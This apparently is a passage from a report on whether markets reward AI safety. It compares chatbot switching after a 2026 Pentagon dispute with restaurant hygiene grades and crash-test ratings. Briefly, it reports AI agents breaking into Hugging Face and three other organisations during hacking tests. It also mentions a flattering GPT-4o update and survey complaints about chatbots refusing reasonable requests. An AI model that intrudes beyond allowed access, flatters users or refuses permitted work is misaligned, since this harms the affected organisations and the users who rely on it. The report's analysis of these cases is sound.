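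Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its number of users. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes the second quarter's revenue largely to developers and businesses, many of them using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September. Revenue growth is therefore weak evidence about the people who changed chatbots on their phones in March.

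A different sort of safety news followed that summer. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI nevertheless reported 1.2 billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions that month, a record. (ChatGPT's share of sessions among six chatbots was 81 per cent, far above its share of users, presumably because its users open it more often.)

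These totals rule out a mass departure, but they don't measure how users reacted to the intrusions, because some people could have left while more arrived. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during tests, so users who wanted to avoid a developer with this problem had no obvious reason to move to Claude.

### What users responded to

In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and OpenAI made a deal with it, all within about a day, so the difference between the two companies was easy to see. People heard about it in the news without looking for it, could form an opinion without knowing how developers test their models, and could install Claude for free in a few minutes. The first three steps of the chain of effects (noticing, understanding and acting) were about as easy as they could be.

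The refusal was also easy to believe. Any developer can claim to have principles, but Anthropic lost government business over its refusal, and the government confirmed the refusal by punishing the company for it. The dispute was still under appeal in October, according to IBTimes UK.

Some people probably misunderstood what Anthropic had refused. Lee writes that the company declined to work with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, and BGR also writes that it turned the deal down. Someone who read only that could easily have thought Anthropic did no military work. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Anthropic had spent years exaggerating what AI could do. She considered it half to blame for the military's interest in using chatbots for unsuitable tasks.

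Users were reacting to what a developer would let one customer do with its product. A company can have strict rules on military use and still test its models badly, so Anthropic's refusal did not show that it tested its models carefully. Nor did the dispute show which company's chatbot was safer to ask for medical advice.

Even so, the reaction is some evidence that customers care about people other than themselves. Autonomous weapons would mostly endanger people who aren't chatbot customers, and economic models often assume that customers ignore harms to others. But domestic surveillance could affect American users directly, and download figures can't show which of the two bothered them more.

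OpenAI responded, which is the fourth step, but with new contract terms rather than more testing. Whether the terms made anyone safer depends on two things customers cannot check: how the Pentagon uses the system, and whether OpenAI would know if the Pentagon broke the terms.

### Other reasons to change chatbots

The dispute was also political. People who disliked the Trump administration had a reason to side with a company it was punishing, whatever they thought about AI. The administration also approved military strikes on Iran around the time it acted against Anthropic. The strikes took place on the Saturday when uninstalls jumped, so some users may have been protesting against the war.

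Claude was attracting attention before these events. In February, Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026) estimated partway through the month that Claude was on track for about 5 million downloads in February, four times its monthly figure six months earlier. According to Lee, Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January. By 22 February it had climbed most of the way to first place.

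Advertising continued after the dispute. Huang reports that Anthropic's US advertising spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 1,184 per cent higher than a year earlier, and OpenAI's rose by more than 800 per cent. Rijo reports that only 0.46 per cent of visits to Claude's website came from paid traffic, but that figure excludes visits by people who saw a television advertisement and then typed in the address.

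Anthropic had also recently released a memory import feature, which lets people bring over what another chatbot has stored about them. This made switching easier for anyone who already wanted to leave. On 13 February, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, so some of its customers were already angry before the Pentagon deal.

The number of people deleting ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on one Saturday. The dispute almost certainly caused most of that jump, for some mix of political and ethical reasons. Advertising and memory imports can explain steady growth in Claude's downloads, but not a sudden rise in ChatGPT deletions. It is much harder to estimate how much the dispute contributed to Claude's growth over the following months. Seema Shah of Sensor Tower, quoted in Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, attributes that growth more to demand from professionals, researchers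 and programmers than to any single event.

### Why people choose a chatbot

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users about why they use one chatbot rather than another. They ran the survey in late 2025, mostly through professional networks and Reddit communities about technology. About 80 per cent of those who gave details used a chatbot every day, so the results may not apply to occasional users.

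Of the 170 people who gave complete answers about which chatbots they used, 82.4 per cent had used at least two in the past six months, and more than half had used three or more. This suggests that learning to use another chatbot is not much of an obstacle. It also fits what happened in March, when people added Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

Awan and colleagues asked respondents to rate nine possible reasons for adopting each chatbot: value for money, answer quality, the ability to handle images and other media, design, speed, suitability for work, recommendations from others, discounts and content policy. The highest-rated reason was design among ChatGPT users and suitability for work among Claude users. Safety was not on the list, so its absence from the results is not evidence that users are indifferent to it. The nearest item was content policy, which was the top reason for using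 xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok attracted people who found other chatbots too restrictive.

The complaints are more informative because respondents wrote them in their own words. The two most common complaints among the 170 people who described their biggest frustration were false or invented answers (22.4 per cent) and censorship, such as a chatbot refusing a reasonable request (15.3 per cent). People who complain about false answers are in one sense asking for a safer product, since a false answer can hurt someone who relies on it.

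The second complaint makes it harder for developers to be rewarded for safety. Users notice when a safeguard blocks a harmless request but not when it stops a stranger from getting help with a crime, so a developer could lose customers over safeguards that work well. A chatbot can stop inventing references without refusing more requests, and a more precise filter can block dangerous requests while letting more harmless ones through. Awan and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in suggesting that reducing false answers conflicts with reducing censorship.

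Of the 69 paying ChatGPT users in the survey, 20.3 per cent said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25 per cent, 14.5 per cent said they would stop using AI tools altogether, and 43.5 per cent said they would keep their plan. Only about 35 per cent would leave over a price rise, which every subscriber would see on the bill. Most would never hear about a change in testing, so it would be surprising if many more left over a developer's safety practices.

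### Protests against safety measures

Before the boycott, ChatGPT users' strongest feelings were partly directed against safety measures. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the model after users objected. The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 of their X posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

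OpenAI had safety reasons to prefer GPT-5. It had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This switching became part of the dispute. OpenAI regarded it as protection for vulnerable people, but it could feel to a user like losing a familiar companion.

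The number of posts doesn't show how many people objected, because one person can post hundreds of times, and people who liked the change had little reason to use the hashtag. Many of the protesters also had complaints unrelated to safety, such as losing a model they had built their work around. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o for six months, so customers evidently have some influence over developers. In this case they used it to bring back a model that OpenAI considered less safe in one respect.

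### Do customers reward safety?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues that the market will reward safe AI. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the events of March give her claim some support. Thousands of people left reviews, deleted an app or paid for a new subscription because of a developer's conduct. In June, Fortune (2026) interpreted the rise in uninstalls in Sensor Tower's data as a sign that brand trust matters to AI users.

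Sceptics think that people mostly choose by habit and quality. Webster (2026), in *The Battle for AI Isn't About Models*, compares chatbots to Amazon, which many shoppers now open without considering anywhere else. The survey by Awan and colleagues is consistent with this, since people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while those who came to it from another chatbot gave it 2.82. Defaults matter as well. Business Standard reports that 81 per cent of users of Google's Gemini chatbot have phones that run Google's Android system, compared with 61 per cent of Claude's users.

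Quality probably explains some of Claude's success too. In a YouGov survey of UK users between March and July 2026, Claude had a net satisfaction score of 56.2 and ChatGPT 46.0, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. When Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributed this partly to the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon in February, but that did not keep customers who preferred a rival's model in August.

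The evidence fits a position between the two. Some customers will act on a developer's conduct when it is in the news and a good alternative is free, but most keep using what they already have. The evidence doesn't show how much customers would pay for better testing, because nobody in March had to choose between a safer chatbot and a cheaper or more capable one.

A choice experiment can measure this. Researchers ask people to choose between two imaginary products that differ in price and several other features, and estimate from many such choices how much each feature is worth to them. This has been done for the security of connected devices. Suppose people are equally likely to choose a chatbot at $20 a month that outside experts have tested and an otherwise identical one at $18 that they haven't. The testing is then worth $2 a month to them, or $24 a year, which would more than cover the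 $15 safety programme in the earlier example. People tend to overstate what they would pay, so the real amount is probably lower.

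## Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene letter grades that restaurants could display in their windows. Economists have since studied how diners and restaurants responded, which gives better evidence than asking people what they would pay for a safer product. Hygiene, like a developer's testing, is largely a credence quality. A diner can't see into the kitchen, and if she falls ill two days later, she may not know which meal caused it.

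### The Los Angeles scheme

County inspectors had visited restaurants for many years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast a three-part report with hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards.

When the cards began, a restaurant started each inspection with 100 points and lost a fixed number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches, and two for a working but dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the score instead of a letter. The county closed restaurants that scored below 60 twice in a row.

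A passer-by could read the card before deciding whether to eat there. A county inspector had checked the restaurant's hygiene, so she didn't have to rely on the restaurant's own claims.

The county contained 88 self-governing cities, and each could decide whether to make restaurants display their cards. In cities that had not adopted the rule, inspectors still issued cards, but restaurants did not have to display them. By the end of 1998, about 80 per cent of restaurants had to display their cards.

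### Whether diners noticed, understood and acted

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with tax records to track individual restaurants' revenue from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene improved or worsened. Compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7 per cent at A restaurants and 0.7 per cent at B restaurants, and lowered it by about 1 per cent at C restaurants. An A therefore brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B, or $13,000 a year for an average restaurant.

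The most convincing part of the study is its comparison of restaurants with and without cards in the same months. Jin and Leslie could make this comparison because inspectors visited restaurants at random times, so some received their first card in February and others not until autumn. A stronger local economy would have helped both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

The evidence on whether diners noticed and understood the cards is indirect. Enough diners must have seen the cards, and known that an A was better than a B, to affect revenue. But revenue figures can't show how many people overlooked the cards, or whether those who saw an A thought it meant more than it did.

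Results from one city may not apply to another. New York introduced letter grades in 2010, and *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) found that restaurants there complied better with hygiene rules but that grading had little or no effect on sales.

Customers' reactions also depend on where they see the information. A card in the window reaches people who have already walked to the restaurant, but many diners choose a restaurant online. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to test the effect of showing hygiene scores on Yelp's pages. Purchase intentions, which include actions such as phoning a restaurant or looking up directions, fell by 12 per cent at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others.

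Dai and Luca then designed a warning that appeared only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores. Purchase intentions fell by a further 9 per cent. The warning added little information to the score, but it was harder to miss. Some customers evidently care about hygiene but overlook the score or don't realise that it is poor.

### Restaurants that show no grade

Diners in Los Angeles County did not assume the worst of restaurants without a grade card. The theory of unravelling predicts that they would, and therefore that compulsory display would hardly matter. Where display was voluntary, A restaurants gained 3.3 per cent in revenue, but Jin and Leslie found no reliable difference between their revenue and that of B or C restaurants.

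Jin and Leslie suggest that diners misunderstood what a missing card meant. News reports had emphasised that restaurants had to display their cards, without explaining that many cities were exempt. A diner who saw no card could therefore think the inspector hadn't come yet, and a restaurant with a B could hide it without much harm to its business.

Hygiene scores nevertheless rose almost as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory. Voluntary cards may work nearly as well, or restaurants may have expected their city to make display compulsory within months and started cleaning early. Jin and Leslie consider the evidence too weak to count for or against unravelling.

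They also ask why restaurants with good scores hadn't put up their own posters before 1998. Disclosure may not have been profitable until the county provided a standard card. A home-made "94 out of 100" sign means little to a diner who doesn't know what other restaurants score.

In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants can choose whether to disclose their grades. Bederson and colleagues (2018), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that many did not, including some of the cleanest. Those that did tended to have weaker As or stronger Bs.

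Bederson and colleagues attribute this partly to countersignalling, in which a seller shows confidence by not bothering to prove its quality. If a restaurant has an excellent reputation and an almost perfect score, its customers already expect a clean kitchen, and a card would group it with cafés that only just earned an A. A café with no reputation has more to gain from showing the card. The best restaurants then don't display their cards, and neither do the worst, which want to hide a low grade.

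This explanation is inferred from which restaurants disclosed their grades, so other motives may have played a part. But a diner who assumed the worst of every Maricopa restaurant that didn't disclose its grade would have avoided some of the cleanest ones. If the same is true of AI developers, customers who saw "not disclosed" beside a developer's name would not know how to interpret it.

### Whether restaurants became cleaner

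The average hygiene score in Los Angeles County rose from about 75 in early 1997 to 90 in late 1998, but most of the increase came from changes in the scoring rules. In July 1997, inspectors stopped deducting points for their overall impression of a restaurant, which added about 8 points. A smaller change in March 1998 added 2.3. Jin and Leslie estimate that the grade cards added 4.4 points where restaurants had to display them and 3.3 where display was voluntary.

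These estimates are less secure than the revenue findings. Every restaurant inspected after 16 January 1998 received a card, so Jin and Leslie could not compare inspections with and without cards in the same months. The cities' different adoption dates helped them separate compulsory from voluntary display, but to estimate the cards' overall effect they had to compare scores before and after January 1998. Anything else that changed at that time could distort the result.

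Inspectors could change how strictly they marked. Average scores had dropped by about two points after the television report, presumably because inspectors had become stricter. The cards gave them a reason to become more lenient, since a B would now drive customers away.

The scores suggest that some inspectors were lenient with restaurants just short of a higher grade. Before the grade cards, scores were spread smoothly. Afterwards, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and a smaller cluster appeared at 80. Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants cleaned just enough to reach 90.

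Letter grades encourage this because they make the point that separates two grades especially valuable. Moving from 89 to 90 raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5 per cent, but any further points, up to 100, left it with the same A. Letter grades in Las Vegas may similarly encourage restaurants near a boundary to lobby inspectors to leave out violations (Makofske, 2022).

Jin and Leslie found some evidence that kitchens really improved. Violations involving the building, such as poor ventilation, damaged walls and inadequate lighting, fell by 19 per cent. An inspector can't ignore broken ventilation as easily as a cook's unwashed hands, because the next inspector will see it too, so restaurants had probably paid for repairs. This doesn't show that they also handled food more carefully, which is harder for an inspector to observe on a short visit.

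Dai and Luca report that San Francisco restaurants that had received a warning on Yelp were less likely to receive another. The restaurants may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have been more lenient out of sympathy.

Grading can also start well and then deteriorate. Ho (2012) found in *Fudging the Nudge* that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A. The study covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, according to the NYU Privacy Research Group's *Comment on "Fudging the Nudge"* (2013). If 98 of 100 restaurants have an A, a diner can use the grades to avoid the other two but not to choose among the 98.

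New York's grades varied more, but Ho found that inspections there were inconsistent and that a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. Diners could notice such a grade, understand it and act on it, yet still reward the wrong restaurants. Grading also diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to resolving disputes over grades.

Ho recommends "transparency about transparency", meaning that the public should be able to examine the grading system. If a city publishes its detailed inspection records, journalists and researchers can check its inspectors for consistency and explain the results to diners.

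### The fall in hospital admissions

Jin and Leslie used hospital records as a measure of hygiene that inspectors couldn't influence. In Los Angeles County, admissions for food-borne digestive illness fell by 13 per cent, from 405 in 1997 to 351 in 1998, while they rose by 3 per cent in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, rose by 3 per cent in Los Angeles, so people there hadn't simply stopped going to hospital. After a more detailed statistical analysis, Jin and Leslie concluded that compulsory grade cards had reduced food-borne admissions by 20 per cent.

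Hospital admissions can fall because diners switch to cleaner restaurants, even if no restaurant improves its hygiene. Suppose clean restaurants put one diner in hospital per million meals and dirty ones put three. If diners divide equally between them, the average is two. If 70 per cent of diners then choose clean restaurants, the average falls to 1.6, a drop of 20 per cent.

To separate cleaner kitchens from diners' movements, Jin and Leslie started from a simple equation:

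admissions = population × [*xr* + (1 − *x*)*h*].

Here *x* is the share of meals eaten in restaurants, *r* is the average risk from restaurant meals, and *h* is the risk from meals at home. The restaurant risk can fall because kitchens improve or because diners choose cleaner ones. Jin and Leslie ranked restaurants by hygiene score and used revenue to measure how far diners had moved up the ranking. They used ranks so that more generous marking would not affect the result unless it changed the order.

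Diners switching to cleaner restaurants could explain only part of the fall in hospital admissions, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had also become cleaner. They found a similar improvement in the safety of meals at home and attributed it to supermarkets, which also received grade cards.

### The salmonella outbreak

The 20 per cent figure became very influential. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung and colleagues present restaurant grading as a model disclosure policy and rely entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have introduced restaurant grades since Jin and Leslie's study.

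In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the finding after using it to plan an experiment in Seattle. They found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20 per cent fall would be hard to detect. To learn why the Los Angeles result was so clear, they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, going back to 1964.

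The longer records showed that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history shortly before the cards appeared. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, and infections fell across the region. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, but its reported salmonella cases fell much as they did in Los Angeles County.

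| Year | Los Angeles County, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, but the outbreak had little effect on the north. Their data also began in 1995, after infections had peaked, so the outbreak's decline looked like an effect of the cards. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if it too had introduced cards in 1998, they found a fall about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

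The original model also wrongly assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions fell by about 17 per cent, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose by about 9 per cent. The model averaged these and predicted a fall of about 5 per cent for both. Los Angeles' own 17 per cent fall in food-borne admissions therefore looked exceptional, although the fall in the rest of the region was just as large.

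After Ho and colleagues corrected the fault and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of the cards was close to zero. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California. They accept that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene there too. This could happen if, for example, a chain raised its standards in every county because of the rule in one.

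*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt this explanation. Infections had been falling since the outbreak peaked in 1994. Inspectors also needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, the original model shows an equally large effect throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998.

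The outbreak also weakens the argument that restaurants became cleaner. Jin and Leslie tried to separate the effect of better kitchens from that of diners switching restaurants, using hospital admissions in Los Angeles from 1996 to 1998, when the outbreak was fading. Safer eggs would have reduced the risk from meals both at home and in restaurants, which is the pattern they found. Without the hospital data, the main evidence that Los Angeles restaurants really improved is the fall in building violations.

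The cards may still have affected health. The corrected estimate is compatible with anything from an 18 per cent fall in admissions to a 22 per cent rise. In an earlier summary, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect. Los Angeles County had only 300 to 450 food-borne admissions a year, so one contaminated batch of eggs could hide any benefit from the cards. It would be even harder to measure whether disclosure by AI developers prevents disasters that happen once a decade, if at all.

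## Crash-test ratings for cars

Car crashes are better documented than food poisoning. A US federal database covers every fatal crash on the country's roads, including the car models and drivers involved. Researchers can therefore check whether cars that do well in laboratory tests also protect people on the road, and those cars generally do.

### From a crash to a star rating

Few buyers can judge how well a car would protect them in a crash. Most will never have a serious one, and those who do can't tell how they would have fared in a different car. Rating programmes crash-test cars for buyers. The US government's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set up its New Car Assessment Program in 1978.

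*Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), a study for NHTSA, describes the original test. Every model hit a barrier at 35 mph with belted dummies in the two front seats. Instruments in the dummies measured the impact on the head (as a score called the Head Injury Criterion), the deceleration of the chest (in multiples of gravity, or g) and the load on each thigh bone. The federal safety standard allowed at most 1,000 for the head, 60 g for the chest and 2,250 pounds for each thigh, but it tested cars at only 30 mph. At 35 mph, fewer than a quarter of 1979 models stayed within these limits.

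A head reading of 900 means nothing to most car buyers, so NHTSA has rated cars with stars since the 1994 model year. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains that the stars are based on functions that turn each reading into a probability of injury. For the overall rating, NHTSA now combines the probabilities for frontal, side and rollover crashes, giving more weight to the kinds of crash that cause more real-world injuries. It then compares the result with an average risk.

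Suppose a car's results imply a 9 per cent chance of serious injury in a frontal crash, 6 per cent in a side crash and 12 per cent in a rollover. If these crashes account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of serious injuries, the car's combined risk is 8.7 per cent. If the average is 15 per cent, its relative risk is 0.58, and the number of stars depends on which band 0.58 falls into. (These figures are invented.)

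NHTSA publishes its calculator every year, so anyone can check the arithmetic. *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (NHTSA, 2014) is a formal correction about how the agency rounds a number that ends in 5. A crash-test engineer following a published formula has much less room to be lenient than Los Angeles restaurant inspectors, who could overlook a violation when a kitchen was a point short of an A.

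The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, runs the second big American programme. Insurers pay claims after crashes, so they have a financial interest in safer cars. IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004) describes its original frontal test, which began in 1995. The driver's side of the car hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph, and IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

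Euro NCAP, the European programme, started in 1996. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups run it and sponsor tests, and carmakers can also pay to have a model tested. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) reports that a car could originally earn 16 points in the frontal test and 18 in the side test. It needed 8 points for two stars, 16 for three and 24 for four. The points reflected how closely a car followed the best available practice, and Euro NCAP did not intend them to predict anyone's chance of injury.

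### Whether ratings predict real injuries

Deaths per registered car are a poor check on crash-test ratings because they mostly reflect how people drive. Among cars built from 1985 to 1987, Kahane reports 520 deaths a year per million registered Chevrolet Corvettes and 60 per million Volvo 740/760s. Crash protection does not explain the whole gap. The Chevrolet Nova was essentially the same car as the Toyota Corolla, yet its death rate was about a third higher even after an adjustment for the drivers' age and sex.

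Kahane got around this by studying head-on collisions. In these crashes, survival depends mainly on the cars' design and weight and the drivers' age and sex, and hardly at all on which driver was speeding. He found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models, or nearly identical ones. He then calculated how many drivers would be expected to die given the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, and compared this with how many did.

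In 125 of the collisions, one car's dummy had recorded more than 56 g in the chest and the other's had recorded 56 g or less. In the cars with the worse reading, 80 drivers died, when Kahane expected 68.2. In the cars with the better reading, 74 died, when he expected 77.6. The reduction in risk is

1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 19 per cent.

Combining all three readings into one score gave a difference of 26 per cent. Kahane chose the weights in that score to fit the same collisions, so this figure may be slightly too high. Overall, he estimated that a driver in a car with an acceptable score had a 15 to 25 per cent lower risk of death than a driver in an equally heavy car with a poor score.

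GAO's *Highway Safety*, a review by Congress's audit office, also found a statistically significant relationship between test results and death rates. But GAO doubted that repeating a test would always give the same result, and noted that frontal tests could predict protection only in frontal crashes.

Lie and Tingvall studied Swedish police reports of crashes between two cars from 1994 to early 2000. For each group of cars, they divided the number of crashes that severely injured or killed its driver by the number that did the same to the driver of the other car:

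*R* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) / (*x*₁ + *x*₃).

Here *x*₁ is the number of crashes that badly hurt both drivers, *x*₂ the number that badly hurt only the rated car's driver, and *x*₃ the number that badly hurt only the other driver. For three-star cars the numbers were 68, 59 and 140, so *R* was 127/208, or 0.61. A lower *R* means better protection.

Heavier cars also protect their drivers better in collisions with lighter cars, and the three-star cars were heavier on average. The table shows *R* adjusted first for the weight of the other car and then for the weight of both.

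| Euro NCAP rating | Adjusted for the other car's weight | Adjusted for both cars' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall conclude that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer than the others. With the effect of weight removed entirely, the advantage is between 16 and 29 per cent, depending on the groups compared. The four-star figure is the least certain because it is based on 59 crashes. A crash into a fixed barrier is like a crash into a car of the same weight, so a light car with four stars may still protect its occupants poorly when a heavy car hits it.

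A higher star rating made no difference to minor injuries, some of which have lasting effects. Lie and Tingvall gave neck injuries as an example and urged Euro NCAP to pay them more attention. Euro NCAP introduced a whiplash test in 2008 (Euro NCAP, 2009).

IIHS found the largest difference in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005), which compared drivers in head-on crashes between rated vehicles. The odds of death were about 74 per cent lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor, with a plausible range of 28 to 91 per cent. When Farmer included other kinds of collision between two similar vehicles, the difference was 34 per cent and could have been due to chance.

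IIHS told the public that drivers of good vehicles were about 74 per cent "less likely to die", but that figure is the reduction in their odds of dying, which differs from the reduction in probability. If the driver of the poor vehicle had a 50 per cent chance of dying, 74 per cent lower odds would give the driver of the good vehicle a chance of about 21 per cent. That is a 59 per cent reduction in probability, which is still very large.

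NHTSA and IIHS were checking their own tests in two of these studies, but the Swedish results support the same conclusion with different cars and a different method. The evidence is good for groups of cars but weak for any particular model. Kahane warns, as do Lie and Tingvall, that a model with a high score may do badly in real crashes.

### The response of buyers and makers

Like restaurant grades, crash-test ratings could work by leading buyers to choose safer cars or by leading manufacturers to improve their cars. The evidence for the second effect is much stronger, and a redesign protects every later buyer, including people who have never heard of the ratings.

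Since September 2007, NHTSA has required carmakers to put star ratings on the price label of new cars, where US buyers can easily see them. The agency says its ratings have helped drive demand for safety. But NHTSA is assessing its own programme, and a convincing test would have to track sales of models rated at different times, much as Jin and Leslie tracked restaurants' revenue.

Redesigns are easier to observe. IIHS later added a small overlap test, in which only the driver's-side front corner takes the impact. The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016) reports that 13 makers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards. The test probably prompted these changes, although some may have come with redesigns the makers had already planned.

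More recently, the Nissan Kicks earned a poor rating in a frontal test that emphasises protection for people in the back seat (IIHS, 2026). Nissan changed the rear seat belts, and cars built after June 2026 earn a good rating. Anyone buying a 2026 Kicks for its rating therefore needs to check when Nissan built it.

Kahane found that 49 per cent of cars from model years 1979 to 1982 had poor combined scores, compared with 9 per cent of those from 1987 to 1991. The risk of death for belted drivers in head-on collisions fell by 24 per cent between the two groups. He did not attribute all of the improvement to the ratings, because the government was also requiring carmakers to install automatic protection such as airbags during this period.

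Carmakers can respond to ratings even if few buyers do. A carmaker that expects a bad rating to reduce its sales may fix the car before finding out whether sales would have fallen. The third step in the chain of effects, in which buyers act, may then be barely visible in sales figures because the fourth, in which carmakers improve their cars, has already happened. Carmakers would presumably stop making these changes if they became convinced that buyers didn't care about ratings.

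### When nearly every car earns top marks

Fewer than 30 per cent of the 1979 models that NHTSA tested would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash. By 2007, 98 per cent of tested models earned them, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008). San Diego's restaurant grades had also clustered at the top, but there is more reason to think the cars had really improved. In Kahane's data, the average head reading fell from 1,052 to 827 over the first dozen years of testing, and the average chest reading fell from 54.9 g to 46.5 g.

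A rating that nearly every car achieves is a problem, even if the cars deserve it. Buyers can't use it to choose between them, and a maker that already has five stars can't raise its rating by making its cars safer.

NHTSA made its ratings harder to earn. It kept the frontal test at 35 mph but changed the dummies and the injuries that counted toward the rating. It also added a test in which the car hits a pole sideways, with a dummy the size of a small woman. NHTSA planned to start with 2010 models but postponed the change by a year. According to Motor1, so many models also did well in IIHS crash tests that IIHS raised the requirements for its top award, adding higher standards for headlights and crash-avoidance systems.

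Raising the standard makes old ratings misleading. A five-star car from 2010 passed easier tests than a five-star car from 2011, and a used-car buyer comparing the two might reasonably assume they were equally safe.

Ratings can also separate cars more finely without telling buyers anything useful. Kahane found no significant difference in the risk of death between cars with exceptionally good scores and those with average ones, though his sample may have been too small to detect one. If the difference really was negligible, a stricter pass mark on the old frontal test would not have identified the cars most likely to save a life. New kinds of crash test, such as the pole test, are more likely to reveal weaknesses that carmakers haven't yet fixed.

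### Designing to the test

IIHS ran its small overlap test on the driver's side because a car on the road always has a driver but not always a front passenger. In 2016, it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one of them, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Of the other six, three were acceptable, two were marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor, according to Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*.

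IIHS also gave the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V an older test, in which the barrier covers 40 per cent of the car's width. Both protected the passenger well, which suggests that the passenger is not simply harder to protect. Becky Mueller of IIHS offers an explanation in *IIHS finds front passenger gets less crash protection*. Makers sell many of these models worldwide, and in countries that drive on the left, the older test hits what Americans call the passenger's side. Makers had therefore strengthened both sides for the older test, but often only the driver's side for the newer one, which testers had run only on that side.

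IIHS began rating the passenger's side and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018 models. AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reports that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good. None had a poor or marginal structure, a common fault in the SUVs. Because midsize cars and SUVs are different types of vehicle, the new rating may not account for all of the improvement.

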